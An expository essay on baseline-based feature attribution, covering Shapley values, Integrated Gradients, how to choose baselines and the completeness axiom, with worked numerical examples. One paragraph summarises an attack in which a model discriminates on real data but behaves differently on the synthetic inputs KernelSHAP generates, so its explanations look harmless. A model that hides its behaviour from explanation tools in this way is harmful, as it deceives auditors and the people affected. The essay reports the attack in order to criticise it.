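# Baseline-based axioms for feature attribution and feature interactions

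## Attributions, interactions and the function used as an example

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. Interaction methods do the same for groups of features, because two features can have an effect together that neither has alone. Many methods of both kinds measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input at which the features count as absent.

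There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). One response is to state axioms, properties that any acceptable method must have, and see which methods satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, did this for interactions and proved that exactly one way of scoring every group of features satisfies four axioms: completeness, the null feature condition, a restricted form of linearity and a baseline test for interactions.

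### What an attribution is

These methods treat a model as a function F that takes n numbers, the features x₁ to xₙ, and returns one number. In an image classifier, the features are pixel intensities and F(x) can be the score for one class. Two networks that compute the same F count as the same model, even if their internals differ.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution of the prediction at an input x, relative to a baseline x', as a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of feature i to F(x). The numbers usually add up to the change F(x) − F(x'), since a contribution is always relative to something. For object recognition, they used a black image as the baseline.

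People want attributions partly for debugging. When Sundararajan and his co-authors computed them for a network that sorts questions by type, they found that the word "charles" counted toward classifying a question as yes/no.

An attribution describes only the function, though. If a credit model relies on a person's postcode, the attribution may well show it, but moving house wouldn't necessarily change that person's chance of repaying. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal claims only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and that these assumptions are rarely stated in print.

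### The example

The definitions are easier to follow on a small function. Take

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 4 + 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₁²x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃

with the input x = (1, 1, 1) and the baseline x' = (0, 0, 0). At the baseline F is 4 and at the input it is 14, so there are 10 units of change to divide.

Most methods divide them by using inputs that lie partway between x' and x. For a group S of features, x_S is the input in which the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. For example, if S = {1, 3}, then x_S is (1, 0, 1). Each of the three features is either in S or not, so there are eight possible groups.

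| Group S | x_S | F(x_S) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 6 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 4 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 8 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 6 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 14 |

Feature 2 alone lowers the output from 4 to 3, but when feature 1 is present, it raises the output from 6 to 8. Feature 3 has no effect alone or with just one of the other features, but when both are present, it raises the output from 8 to 14. So feature 3's contribution is undefined until we choose which row to start from, or how to combine its effects from different rows.

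### Interactions and their order

An attribution method gives only one number per feature, so it has to assign joint effects to individual features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare this with scoring pairs of features, using the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ − 15, again with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. The term x₁x₃ adds 1 only if features 1 and 3 are both present. A method that scores pairs can give 2 to feature 1, −3 to feature 2 and 1 to the pair {1, 3}. The Shapley value, an attribution method whose formula is given below, splits the joint effect equally and returns 2.5, −3 and 0.5. Both lists add up to 0, the change in the function, but the second doesn't show that feature 3 has no effect without feature 1.

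An interaction is an effect of a group of features beyond the sum of their separate effects. This definition is ambiguous for three or more features, because a trio contains pairs that may already interact. One could count everything that happens within the trio, some weighted average of it, or only what the trio adds to the effects of its single features and pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the last meaning, which they call marginal interaction, and "interaction" has that meaning from here on.

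An interaction method of order k gives a number to every non-empty group of at most k features. Attribution is the case k = 1. With three features, a method of order 2 returns six numbers and a method of order 3 returns seven. Methods usually give the empty group a number too, but this is the output at the baseline (−15 in the example just given) and is not part of the change being divided. A method has full order when k equals n, the number of features.

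The number of groups a full-order method must cover grows quickly with the number of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, with one feature per pixel, has almost 50 million pairs, and the total number of groups has more than three thousand digits. For models of that size, a full-order method is mainly a theoretical tool that defines what there is to report before anyone decides how to shorten it.

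### The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each switch changes F by some amount, and the feature that has just switched gets the credit. Since the amounts depend on the order of switching, the method averages over all possible orders. In symbols:

Shapᵢ = Σ w(S) · ( F(x_{S∪{i}}) − F(x_S) ), where w(S) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

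The sum runs over all groups S of features that don't include feature i, including the empty group, and s is the number of features in S. The difference in parentheses is the effect of switching on feature i when the features in S are already on. The weight w(S) is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

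*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount times the foreign price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending goes from 4 to 90. The earlier quarter is the baseline. How much of the increase of 86 comes from the larger amount depends on the price and the exchange rate. The extra unit costs 1 at the old price and the old rate, 12 if only the price has changed, 1.5 if only the rate has changed, and 18 if both have. The Shapley value for the amount is therefore 1/3 + 12/6 + 1.5/6 + 18/3, or about 8.58. The price gets 62.33 and the exchange rate 15.08, and apart from rounding the three add up to 86.

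Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper, works with slopes instead. The slope of F in feature i (its partial derivative) is the rate at which F changes as xᵢ changes. It's tempting to take the slope at the input and multiply it by the distance the feature has moved. In the purchasing example this gives 18, 82.5 and 30, for a total of 130.5, when spending only rose by 86. The slopes are much steeper at the end than they were at the start, and the shortcut treats the steep ones as if they had applied all along. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole way:

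IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ') · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x' + t(x − x')) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + t(x − x') moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so all features change in proportion. The integral is the average slope in feature i along this line, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i covers. For the amount in the purchasing example, the slope rises from 1 to 18 and averages 8.58. The distance is 1, so the attribution is 8.58, the same as the Shapley value.

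Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always agree only for functions built from terms in a single variable and products in which no variable has a power above one. The purchasing example is such a product, but the function F above isn't of this kind, because it contains the term 3x₁²x₂. Replacing that term with 3x₁x₂ leaves all eight rows of F's table unchanged, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. The Shapley value uses only those rows, so the exponent doesn't affect it. Integrated Gradients uses the points in between, where the exponent does make a difference.

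Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value sometimes disagree sharply. Suppose the function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output goes from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller value, so the output changes only with x₁ and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to it. The Shapley value switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only at the second switch, so each feature gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, give this example and call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

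The Shapley value is defined for any function, but calculating it exactly requires the value of F at all 2ⁿ points x_S. Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation at around 20 features; beyond that, people estimate it from a sample of orders. Integrated Gradients typically takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but the gradient has to exist along the line. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient exists nowhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole line lies on the crease where x₁ = x₂.

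### Cost sharing, and why people choose methods by axioms

Both formulas come from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several agents each demand some quantity of a good or service, a cost function gives the joint cost of meeting all the demands, and a method divides that cost among the agents. Moulin's *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (2002) traces the axiomatic work on such problems back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), Shubik recalls proposing in 1962 that Shapley's axioms be read as accounting conventions, which a firm could use to assign joint costs to its divisions. He adds that accountants want the books to balance, even if economists may wonder why anyone should assign overheads at all.

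In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978), Billera, Heath and Raanan used the theory to set charges for a service that an institution buys in bulk and many small users pay for. The rates had to be fair and cover all costs. The institution was Cornell University, according to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984).

Attribution can be treated as cost sharing in which the features are the agents, the feature values are their demands, the model's output is the cost and the attributions are the agents' shares. At the baseline, no agent demands anything. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that, under this correspondence, Integrated Gradients generalises the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method, and the Shapley value of features generalises the Shapley-Shubik method.

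Cost sharing does not match attribution exactly, because a cost function never falls when a demand rises, whereas a model's output can fall when a feature appears, as it does in the table when feature 2 appears alone. Sun and Sundararajan point out that negative attributions can therefore make sense where negative cost shares do not. A theorem about cost functions also need not hold for models. Sundararajan and colleagues apply one such theorem to models on the grounds that cost sharing is attribution with the baseline at zero, but this reasoning leaves out the restriction to functions that never fall. Sun and Sundararajan had been more careful, saying only that they suspected the uniqueness results would carry over with some modification. The theorem on the four axioms avoids the problem because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state it for arbitrary functions.

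Machine learning also took from economics the practice of choosing methods by axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues explain why they gave up on using empirical tests instead. One existing test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. But the altered images can look unnatural, and the score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like them in training. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But the object's surroundings may also matter to the network. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, some of the attribution fell on the leaf. When a test goes badly, the cause may be the altered data, the model or the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that distinguished between these causes.

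Axioms at least let us assess the method separately from the model and data, because we can prove whether a method satisfies an axiom without reference to any particular network or dataset. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method altogether, which seems too strong because axioms rule out only the faults that somebody thought to exclude. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, the null feature condition and full linearity, but they give different attributions for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers.

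## The baseline as a model of absent features

The formulas for the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients take the baseline as given, and the choice of (0, 0, 0) for the function F was only a convenience. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline with a short argument about blame. When people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For a network, the baseline input supplies the "without it". Step by step, the argument is:

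1. Crediting a feature with an effect means comparing the actual output with the output in another situation.
2. In that other situation, the feature is absent.
3. A network can't run with a feature missing, because it must receive some number for every feature.
4. Some number therefore has to stand for absence, and the baseline is the list of these numbers.

### From blame to a baseline

The gradient isn't enough to explain what produced a model's output, because it only measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They ran Inception V4, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, on images lying between a baseline and a photograph. The score for the correct class rose early as the images moved away from the baseline, then hardly changed. At the photograph, the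 gradient can therefore be close to zero even for pixels on which the output depends heavily. To find out what produced the score, we need to compare the photograph with a more distant input.

But the comparison may not have to be with absence. In the purchasing example, the baseline was the earlier quarter, when nothing was absent, and the attributions still explain the rise in spending. The idea of absence comes from game theory, where a player either belongs to a coalition or doesn't, but many features can't be absent. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of blood sugar, which every patient has at some level. Someone who asks why a model rates a patient as high-risk may want the patient's level compared with a healthy one. Attributions computed with different baselines are therefore answers to different questions and should differ, as Sarpong and Commey accept.

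Most models need a number for every feature, but transformers can run with some features hidden. These networks, which are behind most language models, read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and pass information between positions through attention. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides a token by changing the attention mask so that no position can draw on it. The token keeps its place in the sequence and needs no replacement. The study tests attributions this way, hiding up to 20% of the tokens in order of their scores. The same method could be used to calculate Shapley values, which require only the model's output for each group of present features. Integrated Gradients could not use it unchanged, because the line it integrates along needs a starting point.

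We may have to insert some number for an absent feature, but that doesn't mean any number can represent absence. The model processes the inserted value like any other value. If it has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, it will predict high risk for a blood sugar of 0. Whether a value removes a feature's information depends on the trained model, so someone has to check it.

### The example under two baselines

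Suppose we change the third baseline value of the running example from 0 to 1, so that x' = (0, 0, 1). F(x') is still 4, leaving the same 10 units to divide.

| Baseline | Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Shapley value | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | Integrated Gradients | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Shapley value | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Integrated Gradients | 7 | 3 | 0 |

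Under the new baseline, feature 3 is 1 from the start, so the term 6x₁x₂x₃ reduces to 6x₁x₂, and only features 1 and 2 still have to switch. If feature 1 goes first, the output moves from 4 to 6 and then to 14, which gives 2 units to feature 1 and 8 to feature 2. If feature 2 goes first, the output moves from 4 to 3 and then to 14, which gives −1 to feature 2 and 11 to feature 1. The averages are 6.5 for feature 1 and 3.5 for feature 2.

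For Integrated Gradients, the line now runs through the points (t, t, 1). The slope in feature 1 is 2 + 6t² + 6t, which averages 7, and the slope in feature 2 is −1 + 3t² + 6t, which averages 3. With both methods, feature 3 loses two units, and features 1 and 2 gain one each.

I don't think either baseline is mathematically wrong. If feature 3 is ordinarily 1, it makes sense to explain the output by the effects of features 1 and 2 in that state. If feature 3 had to be added, it should get a share of the attribution. We can't tell from F alone which description fits.

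### Features that equal their baseline value

Feature 3 gets zero attribution under the second baseline for any F, even if the feature is decisive for the model. Whenever a feature's input value equals its baseline value, adding the feature to a group S leaves x_S unchanged, so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero. In the formula for Integrated Gradients, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ') is zero.

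With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, even where they make up the object in the picture. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, Inception V4 correctly classified a photograph as a killer whale, but the attributions did not highlight the black parts of the animal. A baseline of another colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues also give the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, although such a level would be fatal.

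Whether this is a defect depends on whether a black pixel is an absent feature. If it were, zero would be the right attribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues agree that a method shouldn't highlight missing features. But the baseline uses black to represent absence, and objects can also be black. In Integrated Gradients, the effect extends to very dark pixels, because the method multiplies their average slope by their small difference from the baseline.

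### Candidates for images

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it is a valid input and people see nothing in it. Image networks also produce scores close to zero on it, so the attributions add up to roughly the network's output and a reader can ignore the baseline.

But a neutral output is weak evidence that features are absent. In the running example, the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the same output, but feature 3 gets 2 units of attribution with one and none with the other. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that someone could construct an image that scores near zero but contains structure of its own, which would then show up in the attributions. So they also ask that the baseline convey a complete absence of signal, which brings back the original problem of how to recognise absence.

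Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternative baselines. Using the valid image furthest from the input ensures that no pixel is close to its baseline value, but that image contains a great deal of information about the original. A blurred copy of the input looks more like missing information to a person, but it gives higher attributions to pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring hardly changes the others. Random noise avoids any fixed colour. Some random pixels will land near the true value by chance, so researchers usually average the attributions over many draws.

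Expected gradients (Erion and colleagues) averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training set, though this produces a different decomposition, as a later section explains. Every baseline is then a natural input, and no colour is excluded from credit. The method converges more slowly, so with the same number of samples its attributions come less close to adding up to the right total. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also finds that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. I would treat this criticism with some care, since background that looks irrelevant to a person may matter to the network.

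### Candidates for text

Intuition helps less with text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and few people have a view on which list looks empty. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the all-zero embedding is a good baseline. They explain this by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. However, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that Integrated Gradients showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and speculates that the zero baseline is the cause.

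Many language models have special tokens that might make better baselines. A padding token fills short texts up to a standard length. A mask token replaces random words during training, and the model learns to predict them. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the mask token because the padding token gets no training, so its embedding could lie near some words and far from others. The mask token has replaced many different words, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to all of them.

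*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token to padding and measures the model's output at both baselines. At sequence length 1 the outputs were similar, 1.36 for the mask token and 1.40 for padding. At length 25 they were 0.05 and 0.80, and at length 100 they were 0.07 and 1.12. The paper suggests that training has changed the padding embedding, while *Sequential Integrated Gradients* assumes the opposite. The case for the mask token therefore depends partly on how a particular model handles padding, and the output figures have the same weakness as all neutral outputs.

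A better reason to trust the mask token is that the model has learned to treat it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives this reason for a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens at any position. Autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time and include most chatbots, have no baseline that they were trained to treat this way, so zero embeddings and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them.

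*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token and describes the procedure as free of out-of-distribution artefacts, meaning effects that arise only because the input is unlike the training data. This is plausible for a model trained with masks, but doubtful for one trained only to predict the next token, because the mask token is itself unlike its training data.

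Work on language models still represents absent features in different ways. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a model's uncertainty about its answer to a multiple-choice question. Its attributions use 256 reference prompts from the training data for SmolLM3, and average the results from three collections of 1,024 prompts each for Llama. To check the attributions, the study sets the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero and compares the effect with the average for 20 randomly drawn tokens. Absence is therefore defined by reference prompts in the attribution but by a zero embedding in the check. The check is still informative, but a poor result could come from this mismatch.

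### Experiments on what removes information

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure whether a replacement value represents a feature's absence. If a feature is absent, its own effect and every interaction that involves it should disappear, and no new interactions should appear.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is w. With the baseline (2, 3), the function is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline, so the only effect is the interaction between them, and each feature has a Shapley value of w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), the same function seems to contain a constant of 2w, an effect of −4w from feature 1, an effect of −3w from feature 2 and an interaction of 6w. The Shapley values become −w for feature 1 and 0 for feature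 2. They conclude that a wrong baseline makes one effect look like several, and that the best baseline is the one that produces the fewest effects.

They then divided 20 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10 into 8 × 8 grids and hid random cells. For each way of filling the hidden cells, they compared the total strength of the interactions with that in the original image, after subtracting the amount found in pure noise. Lower values are better.

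| What fills the hidden cells | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean over the dataset | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the visible cells | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Baseline learned by the authors' method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On MNIST, filling cells with zeros left more interaction strength than the original images had, so the zeros must have created some of it. The ranking of the simple choices also changes between datasets, with the mean doing well on digits but worst on photographs. The learned baseline did best, which is less surprising because Ren and colleagues chose its values to keep interactions few and weak.

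The same problem affects the test on artificial functions with known answers. The learned baseline led to correct Shapley values for 100% of the features, compared with 83% for zero and 73% for the mean, but the "correct" baseline was itself the one that made the function simplest. On a decision tree for MNIST, where the correct values came from the tree's structure, the gap was smaller, with 96.8% for the learned baseline, 93.0% for zero and 92.9% for the mean.

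The simplest description may not identify absence. In the running example, the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives four non-zero effects: 2 for feature 1, −1 for feature 2, 3 for the pair {1, 2} and 6 for all three features. The baseline (0, 0, 1) gives only three: 2 for feature 1, −1 for feature 2 and 9 for the pair. On this input alone, simplicity favours the second baseline, which removes feature 3 from the explanation. A baseline equal to the input would be simpler still, since it leaves no effects at all. Ren and colleagues add up the effects over many inputs, and a shared baseline can't equal every input. But they still assume that simplicity identifies absence, and they defend this by appeal to Occam's razor.

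Other experiments compare baselines by the attributions they produce. Sturmfels and colleagues calculated attributions for 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a mean value or a blurred version, and recorded how fast the score for the true class fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, which suggests that a baseline may score well partly because it represents absent features the same way the test does. When the researchers instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random noise.

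Judging a baseline by whether its attributions look right is no more reliable. On a census dataset, Ren and colleagues' learned baseline ranked occupation above marital status as an influence on income, and they cite this match with everyday experience in its favour. Sturmfels and colleagues show how such a judgement can go wrong. They altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit, and a network trained on these images got above 99% accuracy by relying heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector produced "explanations" that traced the digits and looked right. Expected gradients with training images as baselines looked wrong because they highlighted the corner, although the network was using it.

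*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 ways of replacing pixels on ResNet50, another image classifier, using 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues were studying tests of attribution methods, but these tests replace pixels just as baseline methods do. They argue that a good replacement should remove information and keep the image reasonably similar to the training data. They measured the first by how far the network's scores fell and the second by how close the altered image was to other images in the network's internal representation. None of the 11 did both, and those that removed information well also produced the strangest images.

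For most replacements, the network still confidently predicted a class when the replacement filled the whole image. This is evidence against treating a uniform or noisy image as neutral. Picard and colleagues propose designing a baseline for each network by finding an image that produces zero activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They report a better compromise than with existing baselines. If they are right that a good baseline depends on the model, no single replacement value will represent absence for image classifiers in general.

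### Inputs unlike the training data

Even a sensible baseline can lead to strange inputs, because baseline methods also need the model's output at points between the baseline and the actual input. Suppose a credit model uses age and years in the current job. The applicant is 60 and has held the job for 35 years, and the baseline is a 25-year-old who has held it for one. Both people could exist, but the Shapley value also requires the model's output for a 25-year-old with 35 years in the job.

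Sarpong and Commey object that the model never trained on such cases, so its output there is extrapolation. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected tests that alter pixels for much the same reason, which makes the objection awkward for them. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the blended images Integrated Gradients uses don't belong to the training distribution either.

Attackers can also exploit this problem. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values. The attacker builds a model that discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look harmless.

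One could reply that the function is defined at every input, likely or not, and that an attribution describes the function. I think this reply works for someone who wants to understand the model as a mathematical object. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model treats applicants, because the model's output for an impossible applicant can change the explanation given to a real one.

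Ren and colleagues reply that an input that looks bizarre to people may not trigger anything unusual in a network. In their experiments, white noise triggered far fewer strong interactions than normal images did. So we shouldn't reject a baseline just because it looks unnatural. But the results of Picard and colleagues show that we can't assume an unnatural baseline triggers nothing unusual either, so this has to be checked for each network.

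One way to avoid the artificial combinations is to fill in absent features with values that are plausible given the present ones. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, this method beat the simple replacements on CIFAR-10 but did worse than mean replacement on MNIST. The method requires a second model of the data, whose accuracy needs its own check, and it can give credit to features that the function doesn't use, as the section on null features shows.

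Another way is to train the model on inputs with missing parts, as with the diffusion language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* claims that Integrated Gradients then follows a path of states on which the model was trained. The reason given supports a weaker claim, because training covers the two ends of the path, the mask token and the actual word, but not the points between their embeddings. The Shapley value uses only the ends, so it would benefit more fully from this kind of training.

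### Stating the baseline, and when none fits

Since no baseline is right for every model, readers need to know which one produced an attribution. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report additive attributions. One item is the baseline itself, such as zero, the mean or a blurred image. If the method averages over several baselines, researchers should report where they came from and how many they used. A separate item covers how the method defines the output when features are absent, since two studies can use the same reference data but fill in missing features differently. In their worked example for an image classifier, the baseline is a copy of the input blurred with a width of 30 pixels.

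They also propose that dependence on the baseline is a fault if a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the attribution as the only correct one, and is correct behaviour otherwise. This rule seems right for the contrastive reading, where the baseline is part of the question. It is too lenient if a study claims to show what features contribute by being present, because a clearly stated baseline can still be a poor model of absence. For example, a report that openly uses a baseline blood sugar of 0 meets the requirement but may still mislead.

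Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rely on the stronger reading. They treat a feature at its baseline value as absent, by analogy with an agent in cost sharing who demands nothing. Their definitions allow any baseline for any function, but they expect the training data to inform the choice. They concede that a model may have no baseline that represents the absence of features, in which case baseline attributions and interactions "may be ill-suited as explanation tools". The rest of their theory assumes that a suitable baseline exists.

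If a model has no baseline that represents absent features, the formulas still return numbers that add up to F(x) − F(x'). We can use these numbers to explain the difference in output between two particular inputs, as in the purchasing example. But we can't justifiably say that a feature at its baseline value is missing and so can't take part in any interaction.

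## Completeness: accounting for the whole change in output

If the output rises by 10 between the baseline and the input, the attributions should add up to 10. This is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. For an attribution method A it means

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x')

For an interaction method of order k, the sum runs over all non-empty groups S of at most k features:

Σ I_S = F(x) − F(x')

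The sum leaves out the empty group because its effect is the output at the baseline, which no feature brought about. In the running example, the four non-zero effects of the other groups under the baseline (0, 0, 0) are 2, −1, 3 and 6, which sum to 10. Adding the empty group's 4 would give 14, the output itself. Adding 100 to the model's output everywhere would raise the empty group's effect to 104, but the change to be explained would still be 10.

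The Shapley value is complete because switching the features from their baseline values to their input values, one at a time, takes the output from F(x') to F(x). The changes add up to F(x) − F(x') in every order, so their averages over the orders do too. Integrated Gradients is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line from x' to x, multiplying each feature's slope by the difference between its input and baseline values, and summing over the features, gives the rate at which the output changes. Integrating that rate along the line gives the total change.

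Integrated Gradients needs a continuous function to satisfy completeness. Suppose a model returns 0 for x below 1 and 1 for x at or above 1, as a decision tree might. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients returns 0 even though the output rises by 1.

### A unit and a numerical check

Completeness puts attributions in the same unit as the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use that output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium. If age gets an attribution of 40, it accounts for $40 of the difference between the estimated premium and the baseline premium.

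The unit is harder to interpret for classifiers, where F is often the score before it is converted into a probability. In a two-class model with the usual logistic conversion, an increase of 2 in this score can raise the probability from 50% to 88%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%. The attributions sum to the change in the score, not the change in the probability.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that completeness gives the values meaning, since a value of 3 then means that the group contributed 3 to the change. Doubling every value would give the wrong total, unless the change is zero. In their example, the values 2, −3 and 1 add up to 0. Doubling them to 4, −6 and 2 also gives 0, so completeness alone doesn't determine which list has the right scale.

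It's also a useful check on calculations. In practice, people approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients by averaging the slopes at a finite number of points. For the running example, with equally spaced points ending at the input, this gives:

| Points | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.28 | 2.96 | 2.64 | 12.88 |
| 50 | 6.12 | 2.09 | 2.06 | 10.27 |
| 300 | 6.02 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 10.05 |
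| Exact | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

With five points, the total is off by 2.88, and we can see this without knowing the exact attributions. But a correct total doesn't guarantee correct attributions, because errors can cancel. For the function x₁² − x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Using only the slopes at the input gives 2 and −2, which also add up to 0.

### Sensitivity(a) and the flat gradient

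Sundararajan and colleagues begin with a weaker requirement, which they call Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They derive it from completeness as follows:

1. By completeness, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), which isn't zero.
2. All other features equal their baseline values and get zero, so the feature that differs gets the whole of F(x) − F(x').

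Step 2 assumes that features at their baseline values get zero attribution, which completeness doesn't guarantee. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients meet this condition, but a complete method need not. For example, a rule that always attributes the whole change in output to feature 1 is complete, but it gives feature 2 nothing even when only feature 2 differs from its baseline. So completeness implies Sensitivity(a) only for methods that give zero to features at their baseline values, or for models with a single feature.

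The plain gradient violates Sensitivity(a) even with a single feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. It rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and is flat from there on. At the input the slope is therefore 0, and the gradient gives the feature no credit for a change that nothing else could have caused. Multiplying the slope by the distance doesn't help, since 0 · 2 is still 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the distance 2 by the average slope of 1/2 and returns 1.

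### What completeness leaves open

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so any three numbers that add up to 10 satisfy it in the running example. The attributions from the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients do, but so do (10, 0, 0) and (1,000, −990, 0).

Completeness determines much more when combined with other axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that if a function depends on only one feature, completeness and the null feature condition together require a method to give that feature the whole change. If we add linearity, the same holds for each term in a sum of one-feature functions. Attribution methods that satisfy all three axioms can differ only in how they divide interactions.

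Taimeskhanov and Garreau see this as a drawback and call completeness and the null feature condition "overly restrictive". They prove that, for smooth models, any method that satisfies the three axioms and isn't too sensitive to small changes in the model gives attributions close to the slope times the distance from the baseline. The gap is at most L · d · M / 2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L is a limit on how sensitive the attributions are to changes in the model.

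If the model is linear, M is zero and the formula is exact, but the gap can be large for a curved model. In the running example, the distances are all 1, so multiplying them by the slopes at the input gives 14, 8 and 6, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 6, 2 and 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks. As the smoothed network approaches the original, its curvature at the kinks increases and the bound grows without limit. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope times the distance is 0, while every complete method gives 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem doesn't establish that the axioms are too restrictive for such networks.

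### Methods without completeness

Completeness does not apply to some methods, such as GradCAM, which highlights the regions of an image that matter for a class, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note, neither uses a baseline, so there is no change F(x) − F(x') to divide among the input features.

Papers disagree on whether layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, aims for completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues write that its designers considered completeness desirable, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list LRP among the methods that don't attempt it. The disagreement is probably about which total the attributions should add up to. LRP is designed to conserve the output score itself, not its difference from a baseline.

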